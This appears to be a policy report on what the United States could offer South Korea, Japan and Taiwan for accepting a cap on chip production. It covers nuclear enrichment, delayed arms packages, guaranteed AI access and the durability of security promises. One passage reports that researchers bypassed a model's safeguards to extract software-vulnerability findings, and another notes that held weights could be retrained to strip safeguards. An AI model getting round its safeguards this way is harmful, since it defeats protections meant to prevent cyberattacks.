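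Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association argues the opposite in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* (2025). Either enrichment or reprocessing would let South Korea produce material for nuclear weapons while the country is debating whether to have its own arsenal. Japan acquired its plants in a political climate far more hostile to nuclear weapons, whereas polls have found that most South Koreans favour a South Korean bomb. North and South Korea also promised in a 1992 declaration not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. The North broke that promise long ago, but by acquiring such plants the South would give up one of its remaining arguments for holding the North to it.

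Latency also gives Washington less warning of a South Korean bomb. Washington had more than a year to stop South Korea's reprocessing plant in the 1970s. If plants were already running, a president might have only months. South Korea could also use its ability to build a bomb quickly as leverage. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) describes other states doing this. Yoon's remark in January 2023 came shortly before Washington offered closer consultation. With enrichment plants, South Korea could hint at building a bomb whenever it wanted a larger chip quota.

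Other governments would notice any nuclear rights that Washington gave Seoul in return for its consent. In July 2026 The Korea Times demanded equal treatment for South Korea in *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), because Washington was willing to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. Taiwan could make the same argument. It gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2014 nuclear agreement with the United States, and its consent matters more to a chip cap than South Korea's. But Beijing has long treated a Taiwanese bomb as grounds for war, so even a civilian enrichment or reprocessing plant on the island could provoke the Chinese attack that American protection is meant to prevent.

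Predictions of a nuclear cascade, in which one country's bomb leads its neighbours to build their own, have a poor record. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. That is some reason to doubt that South Korean enrichment would lead Japan and Taiwan to build bombs. But the number stayed low partly because Washington spent decades restricting enrichment and reprocessing, including in South Korea and Taiwan. The record is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if Washington started allowing them in exchange for consent to the chip cap.

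The risk also lasts longer than the benefit. A future South Korean government could leave the cap and return to full chip production, but the United States could not take back what Korean engineers had learned about enrichment. A US president who allowed enrichment in exchange for the cap would have spread a dangerous technology and might still fail to limit chip production.

A joint enrichment plant on American soil would avoid much of this. South Korea could own a share and have a guaranteed right to the fuel without learning to enrich uranium itself. In August 2025 Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned reactor operator, agreed to explore investing in the expansion of an Ohio enrichment plant owned by the American company Centrus. A joint plant would meet South Korea's need for fuel, but it would not satisfy any wish for latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly. A similar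 offer of a shared regional plant did not satisfy Seoul in 1975.

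## Could arms sales serve as payment?

Unlike a promise of protection, weapons stay with the ally when American policy changes, and Taiwan could use them whether or not American forces came to help. But Taiwan already expects the United States to sell it weapons, pays for them itself and often waits years for delivery. In 2026 President Trump also held back a $14 billion package and described it as a bargaining chip with China.

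### What the buyer controls after delivery

A president can break a promise to fight on the first day of a war, but cannot take back missiles already delivered to Taiwan. The buyer of complex weapons still depends on the seller for spare parts, software and munitions. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) lists two support contracts from that month alone. The US Air Force hired General Atomics to maintain Taiwan's SeaGuardian drones until August 2029, and another company to support Taiwan's F-16 training centres until January 2032.

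Even small parts can cause problems with arms deliveries. Taiwanese media reported that some ALTIUS attack drones arrived in March 2026 without chargers, because the chargers contained Chinese components, and that American technicians had to come and service the drones.

Simple weapons such as shoulder-fired Stinger missiles need much less US support after delivery than fighter jets do. Taiwan would keep more of their value if a later president stopped cooperating, so they would be a safer form of payment.

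### Why some partners get arms and others get alliances

*To arm or to ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) explains how a great power chooses between arming a weaker state and promising to defend it. The great power first considers how far the two share enemies, and then whether the weaker state could hold off its main enemy alone. In this theory, "costly arms" are transfers with at least two of three features: they are large, they include offensive weapons, and they follow a lasting arrangement.

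| | Partner is weaker than its enemy | Partner can handle its enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Interests closely match | Alliance and costly arms | Alliance without costly arms |
| Interests partly match | Costly arms, no unconditional alliance | Neither |

Taiwan moved from the top left of this table to the bottom left. Until the early 1970s, Washington and Taipei both saw China as a serious threat, and the United States gave Taiwan an alliance and weapons. President Nixon then sought China's help against the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger told Chinese leaders about American troop withdrawals from Taiwan, but not about the coming increase in military aid. Planned aid and arms credits grew from $56 million in 1972 to $141 million in 1975. Arms sales continued under the Taiwan Relations Act after the alliance ended.

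Israel is the second case. The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations gave it few weapons and no alliance. American officials turned to large arms transfers in the later 1960s, as their view of the local military balance changed. Israel still has no defence treaty with the United States, but in 2015 it received 55 percent of American foreign military financing, while all 32 treaty allies together received 2 percent.

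On this theory, the United States arms Taiwan because it does not want to promise to fight for the island. Taiwan's leaders might therefore see an offer of more weapons as a sign that they will not get that promise. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues also found little evidence that American officials sold Taiwan arms mainly to gain influence over it. The officials wanted Taiwan to be able to deter China, and would presumably want that with or without a chip cap.

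### The two packages

In December 2025 the Trump administration approved about $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan, the largest package so far. It included HIMARS mobile rocket launchers, Paladin howitzers, ALTIUS drones, a battlefield communications network, and Javelin and TOW anti-tank missiles.

Congress informally cleared a second package, worth about $14 billion, in January 2026. The administration must formally notify Congress before the sale can go ahead, and it had not done so by 9 November, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. The package reportedly contains Patriot interceptors, NASAMS air-defence systems, and more Javelin and TOW missiles.

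After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Trump said he was holding the package "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip for us". He also said he and Xi had discussed arms sales "in great detail". Doshi recounts in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* that Trump dismissed the Six Assurances, one of which concerned consulting Beijing on such sales, by saying that 1982 was a long time ago.

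Other officials gave different explanations. Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, told the Senate the Pentagon had paused the sale because it needed the interceptors for the war with Iran, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Arms and A Leg To Stand On*. Taiwan said nobody had told it of a delay (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*, 2026). In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the package was under review, not paused, because of its effect on American production capacity, and that Washington did not consult Beijing, according to the Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026).

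The war only partly explains why approval is being withheld. In March, officials said it was not delaying shipments to Taiwan (Zengerle and Martina (2026), in *Iran war is not delaying US weapons shipments to Taiwan, officials say*). That does not strictly contradict the war explanation, because shipping old orders is different from approving new ones. But Doshi points out that the new weapons would not come from American stocks and would take years to reach Taiwan. Withholding approval therefore gives American forces no extra interceptors now, though it could keep Taiwan from competing with them for future production.

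In August, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected Trump to send the US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress soon (Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026)). On 12 September, Japan's Kyodo News reported that Beijing had threatened to cancel that month's summit in Washington if the United States approved new sales. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) mentions reports that Trump wanted to delay the deal until 2028 or 2029. At the summit, Trump presented sales to Taiwan as routine and asked Xi whether China would like to buy American weapons too (Finley's *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (2026)).

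*Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026) reported that the package was still stalled in mid-November. After the September summit, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute had said he could not imagine the administration moving forward with it before early 2027. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

The German Marshall Fund counts this hold as the fourth major interruption of arms sales to Taiwan in 21 years. Its analysts Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk write that China sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales. A Hoover Institution commentary argues that Taiwan has always been a bargaining chip, but one that gives America leverage over Beijing. Even if that is right, a president could not easily offer Taipei the same arms package in exchange for chip limits, because he could use it as leverage over Beijing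 only until he released it, and Taiwan would not get the weapons if he traded them away.

The delay has also hurt Taiwanese politicians who supported the purchase. Taiwan's legislature set aside money for both packages shortly before the May summit. Some members of the opposition Kuomintang had wanted to fund only weapons that Washington had already approved. The delay would strengthen their case for applying the same rule to a chip deal, with no limits on TSMC until the weapons had at least cleared Congress.

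### A $30 billion queue

By the end of October 2026, the United States had announced $30.16 billion of weapons for Taiwan that it had not fully delivered. The backlog was nearly $19 billion in January 2023 (Kavanagh and Cohen, *The Real Reasons For Taiwan’s Arms Backlog*, 2023). These totals overstate what the United States still owes, because an order counts at full value until the last item arrives and the announced values are usually upper limits (Taiwan Security Monitor, *Arms Sales Backlog*, 2026).

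| Order | Announced value | Announced | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 F-16 fighters | $8.0 billion | 2019 | First two arrived in October 2026 |
| Harpoon coastal defence system | $2.4 billion | October 2020 | First batch of missiles due by the end of 2026 |
| HIMARS launchers and missiles | $4.1 billion | December 2025 | Probably complete in December 2032 |
| Paladin howitzers | $4.0 billion | December 2025 | Expected to start in 2030 |

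The F-16s were due in 2024, according to Taiwanese media cited in ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026), but the pandemic and production problems delayed them. Taiwan's defence ministry told legislators in October that only three weapons purchases were behind schedule and that the other 21 were on time. But even a sale that is on schedule can take seven years. If a cap began in 2027 and Taiwan ordered new launchers as payment, TSMC might limit its output for five years or more before the last of them arrived.

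Other buyers want the same weapons. In October 2026 the administration notified Congress of planned sales of 2,020 Javelin missiles to Egypt and 500 advanced Patriot interceptors to Ukraine. Taiwan is waiting for 1,050 Javelins and 102 advanced Patriot interceptors. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence analyst, told Wu and Lai that the problem was manufacturing rather than politics: "They just can't produce so many of these missiles in a short period."

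### Japan and South Korea

Japan depends on the same strained factories. In January 2024 it agreed to buy up to 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles for delivery by early 2028, but it now competes for them with the US Navy, which needs to replace missiles it fired at Iran. Japan also makes Patriot interceptors under licence, but in 2024 a shortage of American seekers, the parts that guide an interceptor to its target, delayed its plans to make more. Washington could offer Tokyo earlier deliveries, but that would delay deliveries to someone else, possibly Taiwan.

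South Korea needs American weapons less than either. Its conventional forces are stronger than North Korea's, and Yarhi-Milo and colleagues use it as their example of a partner with a favourable military balance. It still plans to buy $25 billion of American equipment by 2030, as part of the 2025 trade deal that also included American support for its nuclear-powered submarines.

South Korea also competes with the United States in selling arms. It has sold tanks and howitzers to Poland and air-defence missiles to several Gulf states, often delivering faster than American companies could. Seoul might therefore value help with selling weapons more than permission to buy them. Some Korean aircraft use American engines, so South Korea needs American approval to export them. Washington could promise quick approval and open more Pentagon contracts to Korean companies. American arms makers would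 object, but the deal would help the Korean arms industry, which could employ some of the engineers and workers displaced by a chip cap.

### Do weapons buy cooperation?

*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, a 2011 study by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, found that after the Cold War, countries that received more American military aid tended to cooperate less with the United States later. Governments that cooperated more also tended to get less aid later. One explanation is that a government can take the weapons and still refuse requests if it knows the United States needs it. Taiwan and South Korea would be in that position in talks on a chip cap.

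The finding does not prove that aid makes countries less cooperative, because the United States may send more aid to governments it expects to be difficult, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. Also, the study is about aid, whereas Taiwan, Japan and South Korea mostly pay for their weapons.

Individual cases show that arms can secure narrower concessions. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration made Taiwan pledge restraint towards China before transferring F-84 fighter-bombers. Washington could partly enforce such restraint by withholding weapons, as the Kennedy administration later did when it refused to supply the landing craft and bombers Taiwan would have needed to invade the mainland. In 1982 the United States told China that it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan, and softened Taiwan's reaction with a large new sale and an extension of fighter production on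 the island. Unlike a chip cap, however, that agreement did not need Taiwan's consent.

Israel made a sacrifice closer to the one a cap would require. In March 1975 President Ford suspended talks on new arms deals because Israel would not withdraw far enough in Egypt's Sinai Peninsula. Seventy-six senators objected in a public letter. That September Israel agreed to a withdrawal that included the Abu Rudeis oil fields, which supplied about half of its oil. In return the United States promised weapons, money and help in securing replacement oil. The oil promise directly addressed the economic loss, which weapons alone would not have done. The cases also differ because Israel was returning territory it had captured eight years earlier, while Taiwan would be limiting an industry it built itself.

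### What an arms offer would be worth

A sale is worth less to the buyer than its announced value, because the buyer has to pay for it. Let V be the value of the weapons to Taiwan and P their price. Let a be the chance that Taiwan would get them without a chip deal, and d the chance with one. The deal is then worth (d − a) × (V − P).

Suppose Taiwan values the $14 billion package at $20 billion, a gain of $6 billion over its price, and a deal would raise the chance of delivery from 60 to 90 percent. The offer would then be worth 0.3 × $6 billion, or $1.8 billion. A cap that cut TSMC's operating profit by a tenth would cost the company about $11 billion a year. If the United States gave Taiwan the weapons free, the offer would be worth about $14.4 billion (0.9 × $20 billion − 0.6 × $6 billion), which would cover roughly 16 months of that loss. The weapons could be worth far more if they decided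 whether an invasion succeeded, but Taiwan would have to believe that they would arrive before one.

Taiwan would expect to get many of the weapons anyway, because American law already provides for their sale. Withholding the package lowers that expectation and so makes its release look more valuable, but Taipei would resent having to accept a cap in return for weapons it thought it had already been promised. A cap might also weaken Taiwan's case for receiving arms, because a president who wanted fewer chips would be less persuaded by appeals to the island's chip industry. Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu made such an appeal after the September summit, arguing that arming Taiwan served American interests partly because it let the industry "continue contributing to the world", according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

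Washington could make a better offer by licensing Taiwan to build more American missiles itself. Taiwan assembled F-5E fighters under such an arrangement in the 1970s and 1980s. New production lines would take time and still need some American parts, but they would add to total capacity instead of lengthening the queue. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues note that sharing advanced technology can reduce the supplier's leverage, because the recipient may need the supplier less in future. That would be the main attraction for Taiwan, since a president who later lost interest in the cap could stop sending parts but could not take back the factory or its workers' skills.

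## Could guaranteed access to American AI be part of the price?

A cap would leave an ally with fewer chips for its own AI. Guaranteed access to American chips and AI models could make up for that in a way that weapons or defence promises would not. But no existing American programme offers such a guarantee, and in June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most powerful models for 18 days, with no exception for allies. An ally would have reason, then, to ask for chips or models it could keep using if American policy changed.

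### The chips an ally would go without

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan sell most of their chips and components abroad, but they also want AI accelerators for themselves. Under a cap, they would compete with American companies for a limited supply, and those companies could usually pay more.

South Korea has the largest plans. The science ministry's 2025 programme included a national AI computing centre and an 810-billion-won fund for AI and other new industries, according to a country profile from Hamad Bin Khalifa University. President Lee Jae Myung then proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7.5 billion) on AI in 2026, roughly triple the previous year's amount. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and four Korean business groups. If each chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, the order is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s.

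Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. A revision drafted by the Cabinet Office (2026) includes a section on strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI. The government also plans to give about 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years to a venture that would build a large Japanese model. Japan's main public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Taiwan's plans are more modest. In May 2025 Foxconn and Nvidia announced a supercomputer with 10,000 chips, to be built with Taiwan's government.

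A guarantee could cover the price of chips as well as the number. South Korea's order of 260,000 chips would cost about $10.4 billion at $40,000 each. If a cap cut world output by a tenth and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, prices would rise by 23 percent and the order would cost $2.4 billion more. A guarantee of 260,000 chips at the market price would protect Seoul from being outbid, but Seoul would still have to pay the extra $2.4 billion.

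Access to the models also matters for defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A government with access can look for flaws in the software that runs its banks and power grids before an attacker finds them.

### What Washington offers now

Pax Silica is an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The State Department set it up in December 2025, and Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands joined while it was fighting the MATCH Act. The declaration is not binding, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*. The group grew to 24 members in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined.

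Taiwan takes part in the group without being a signatory. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said in December 2025 that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei (Taipei Times, 2025). A month later the two sides signed a separate statement endorsing the group's principles (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan was still a "non-signatory participant" in late June, when its deputy digital minister attended a summit in Washington (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

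Pax Silica members have received little that would compensate them for a cap, and none of the following measures entitles them to chips. The Philippines is to get a 16-square-kilometre industrial zone, the group's first infrastructure project, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another declaration, which creates five working groups on protecting technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026)). A $250 million fund has also been proposed, but it is unclear how the partners would finance it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

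The American AI exports programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, comes closer to an offer of access. Groups of American companies put together packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and the government helps foreign buyers with diplomacy and finance. Buyers still have to pay, and the packages remain subject to export controls, so the government can still block a sale.

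### Proposals that use access as a reward

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, proposed a broader exchange in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its allies could enforce the arrangement because they control most of the chip supply chain.

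Belfield makes a similar proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would check how each country regulates advanced AI, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" only countries that passed could import the best chips. Inspectors would keep a registry of numbered chips, track changes of ownership and carry out random audits.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the largest models together, in partnership with private companies. They would start with a pilot project, add money gradually and eventually absorb competing projects. Belfield argues for sharing partly because a leading model in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, which almost no company or country could afford alone. A share in such a project might be worth more to Japan or South Korea than a national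 model trained on far fewer chips.

These plans would fit some caps better than others. The largest training run that Belfield considers possible by 2030 would use about 200,000 times as much computation as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. The draft suggests rewarding members with "access to AI infrastructure", which could therefore mean only smaller training runs and the supervised use of existing models. A cap on production alone would allow one large joint project, though that project would use a good part of the year's chips.

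Neither O'Keefe nor Belfield designed their rewards for a world with fewer chips. When output is growing, the United States can promise chips to South Korea without taking any from American companies. Under a production cap, each chip reserved for South Korea would be one that Microsoft or Google could not buy, so those companies would probably lobby against the promise.

### The cut-off of June 2026

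Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. On 2 June 2026 it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. They included Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency (Shin, *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership*, 2026). Japan's finance minister said that day that the country's government and some of its banks had joined under an understanding with the US Treasury (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026).

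A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing members and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to switch the models off for all customers to comply. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

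Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic says the immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

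Allies tried to get exemptions. Britain asked for one and heard there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Three diplomatic sources told Rose, Rinke and Payne of Reuters that delegates at a G7 summit in France discussed a plan with Lutnick to restore access for a few "trusted partners".

Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama told reporters on 16 June that a pause in Japan's testing was not necessarily a major issue. She worried more that the models' three days on the market had already increased the risk of attacks. But Washington had not given Japan a precise official explanation, and Katayama wanted it to treat Japan at least as well as any other country.

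After the cut-off, South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the country's own technology was now "more important than ever", Bloomingbit reported. Experts in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) urged the country to build its own model and use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. Seoul could hardly do either if it agreed to make fewer chips and buy fewer accelerators, so the cut-off gave it another reason to refuse a cap.

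European politicians were angrier. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt AI based on technology from the French company Mistral because it could not depend on its partners' goodwill (Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying on a few models. Earlier in the year, Carney had proposed that Canada, Britain and European countries share computing power with South Korea and Japan, according to The Edge Singapore. Such a group could give Seoul and Tokyo an alternative to an American guarantee, though it would still need chips, which a cap would make scarcer.

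Washington lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He said publicly that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. On 26 June, a group of American organisations had won approval to use Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

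The order showed how little protection existing arrangements gave allies. Japan, South Korea and Britain had signed Pax Silica, and Japan also had its understanding with the Treasury, but the order exempted none of them. The practical harm to South Korea was small because its organisations had login details but had not yet begun using Mythos in earnest. The order also interrupted service for Americans, so it was not aimed only at allies.

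Kerry argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the episode treated allies as adversaries and undercut the government's own efforts to export AI. He compares it with Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which damaged trust in American technology companies for years. But the EU signed Pax Silica while the controls were in force, so anger at Washington did not stop governments from working with it. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that they would join the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Axios adds that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit.

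### Could an ally keep what it was promised?

An agreement could reserve a fixed share of capped output for each ally. If the cap allowed 20 million H100-equivalents a year, a 3 percent share would cover South Korea's entire Nvidia order in one year. The same share would provide fewer chips if the cap tightened, so Seoul would probably also want a guaranteed minimum number of chips. Once the chips were in Korean data centres, Washington could not easily take them back. If Washington broke its promise, South Korea could also withhold HBM, which few other countries could do.

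American companies would still control the chips' designs and much of the software that runs them, and Washington could require export licences for new deliveries. The main security risk is that chips spread over more countries are harder to track, so some could end up in China or in a hidden cluster that breaks the limits on training. Belfield's registry and audits would reduce that risk, but an ally would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

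Putting American data centres on allied soil would achieve less than it seems to. The June order applied to foreign users wherever they were, so a data centre in Busan would have lost Fable 5 at the same moment as one in Virginia. Who owns the machines matters more. An American operator would have to obey an order from Washington, while a Korean owner could switch to a Korean model and keep running, at least until the chips wore out.

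Data centres abroad are also easier for hostile spies to reach, and China could destroy those in Taiwan with missiles or capture their chips in an invasion. Taipei might prefer to own some of its computing capacity in Japan, where it would be safer from capture but would depend on the Japanese government's permission.

The most valuable asset an ally could hold is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. With the weights and enough chips, South Korea could keep using the model even after Washington withdrew its consent. The United States would keep the newer versions and the people who know how to improve them, so the copy would normally soon fall behind. But if the cap came with a ban on large training runs, the copy would stay close to the best available and be much more valuable. To hand over the weights, Washington would need the consent of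 the company that owned the model, or a law compelling the company to provide them.

Letting an ally hold the weights carries the greatest security risk. A thief can copy them without removing anything, and no government can recall a copy that has reached Beijing. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels set out by RAND, an American research organisation. The third level should stop criminal gangs and insiders, but keeping out the most capable states would take the fifth. An ally that held the weights could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

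The two governments could reduce these risks by storing the encrypted weights in sealed machines on the ally's territory. If running the model needed a digital key from each government, Washington could still switch it off at will. The promise would be harder to revoke if the machines accepted the ally's key alone once an American suspension had lasted longer than an agreed limit. With a limit of 14 days, South Korea would have regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the day the first American organisations did. American security officials would probably resist, because the ally could then run the model even if the danger that prompted the suspension was real and unresolved.

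A simpler guarantee would leave the weights under American control and restrict how Washington could suspend access. It could require a written explanation and a time limit for any suspension, and let allied organisations regain access as soon as comparable American ones do. That would give Japan roughly what Katayama asked for and add almost no security risk. But it would only protect access that many allies already have, so it would offer them little in return for a lasting limit on chip production.

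## Can a revocable promise pay for a lasting industrial loss?

An ally that joined a chip production cap would start losing engineers, customers and manufacturing know-how within a few years. In return, it would get mainly a US promise to defend it if it were attacked, perhaps decades later and under another president. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them could gain by breaking it later.

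### Why good intentions are not enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used this idea to explain some wars. In his model, a state expects its rival to grow stronger. The two could agree on terms that both prefer to fighting, but the rival will have a reason to break the deal and demand more once it is stronger. It cannot bind itself not to, and nobody can stop it. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can, even though neither side misreads the other's motives.

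The problem gets worse when states bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Taiwan's chip industry is also a source of power, and a long cap would leave Taiwan with less to bargain with if a later US president offered it weaker protection. Fearon wrote about rivals, but an ally that gives up its leverage early has the same worry.

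Washington would run a risk too, because Taiwan could accept the promise and then exceed its quota. But a president could withdraw the promise in a day, while Taiwan might need years to rebuild what it had given up.

### How quickly can a chip industry recover?

Chipmakers can reverse a brief production cut. Samsung and SK Hynix reduced memory output in 2023 after prices collapsed, restored it as demand returned, and were making record profits by 2026. They kept their factories and most of their staff throughout.

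Replacing a chip factory takes years. TSMC's first plant in Japan took about 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to mass production in December 2024, and its first Arizona plant took about three and a half years. TSMC also introduces a new process generation every two to three years, so a company that stopped for five years would return about two generations behind.

Companies that have stopped developing new processes have rarely caught up. The American foundry GlobalFoundries gave up on the 7-nanometre generation in 2018 and has not returned to the leading edge. Japanese companies dropped out of advanced logic around 2010. Rapidus, founded in 2022 to bring Japan back, had to license technology from IBM and send engineers to New York to learn it, and it has yet to start mass production.

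These companies fell behind because their competitors kept advancing. A cap that held everyone back equally would damage each producer's position less. A freeze of one or two years therefore looks mostly reversible, but one lasting longer than a process generation or two probably would not be.

### A worked example

Suppose a cap costs an ally 100, all of it lost permanently at the start, and American protection is worth 15 a year to the ally for ten years, or 150 in total. If the promise is certain to last all ten years, the ally should accept.

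Now suppose the promise survives each year with probability s and is never restored once it fails. The ally receives 15 in year t only if the promise has lasted t years, so the expected value over ten years is 15 × (s + s² + … + s¹⁰).

| Chance of surviving each year | Chance of lasting ten years | Expected value of protection | Worth a loss of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 68 | No |
| 90% | 35% | 88 | No |
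| 95% | 60% | 114 | Yes |
| 99% | 90% | 142 | Yes |

The ally breaks even if the promise has about a 92.5 percent chance of surviving each year. Small differences in trust therefore determine whether the deal is worthwhile, and an American negotiator and a Taiwanese one could disagree in good faith about whether the same offer was generous. The calculation also overstates the deal's value because it ignores that the ally bears the loss now and benefits later. If the ally values each year's benefit 5 percent less than the previous year's, a promise with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year is worth only as much as an undiscounted promise with about a 90 percent chance. That is below the break-even point, so the ally should refuse.

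A security guarantee can more easily compensate an ally for a short cap. If the ally lost only 20 from a two-year freeze because it could recover most of its position afterwards, two years of protection at 90 percent would be worth about 26.

### How the treaty with Taiwan ended

The United States has withdrawn a promise to Taiwan before. In December 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent the US ambassador in Taipei secret instructions, now published as *Backchannel Message From Secretary of State Vance*. The ambassador was to see President Chiang Ching-kuo urgently and tell him that President Carter would announce US recognition of Beijing at ten o'clock that morning, Taipei time. Washington would give notice on 1 January 1979 to end the defence treaty a year later, and its remaining troops would leave within four months. It would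 honour arms requests it had already approved, and Taiwan could buy selected defensive weapons again after that year. The ambassador was also to assure Chiang that the United States was "not abandoning its interest in the peace and security of the region".

The treaty allowed either side to leave on a year's notice, so Carter did not break it by withdrawing. In the summer of 1978 the Senate unanimously passed a resolution calling for consultation before any termination, according to the Taipei Times (2018), but senators learned of his decision too late to influence it.

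Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter had deprived them of their constitutional role. In December 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court ordered their complaint dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter*, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices called the dispute a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case premature because Congress as a body had not opposed the president. Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter because, in his view, only the president has the power to recognise governments.

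Powell's opinion suggests a possible safeguard, a law requiring Congress's consent before a president can end a defence treaty. A president who ignored such a law would create the kind of confrontation with Congress that Powell found missing. Congress passed one for NATO in 2023, but no court has tested it, and no equivalent law covers the treaties with Japan and South Korea.

American defence treaties have nevertheless lasted well. Since 1952 the United States has had treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, the Philippines and Taiwan, for a total of about 350 treaty-years. It ended the one with Taiwan and, in 1986, suspended its obligations to New Zealand. That is about one loss per 175 treaty-years, or a yearly survival rate above 99 percent, which would easily meet the threshold in the example.

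But Taiwan would make the largest industrial sacrifice and would probably get a presidential statement, the least durable kind of promise, rather than a treaty. If a statement had an even chance of surviving each four-year presidential term, its chance of surviving each year would be about 84 percent, and its value in the example would be about 65.

### What Ukraine received in 1994

Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and received the Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994). In it, Russia, Britain and the United States commit to respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from using force against it and avoid economic coercion. They also agree to seek UN Security Council action if Ukraine faces aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arise about these commitments, but the text does not oblige them to defend Ukraine.

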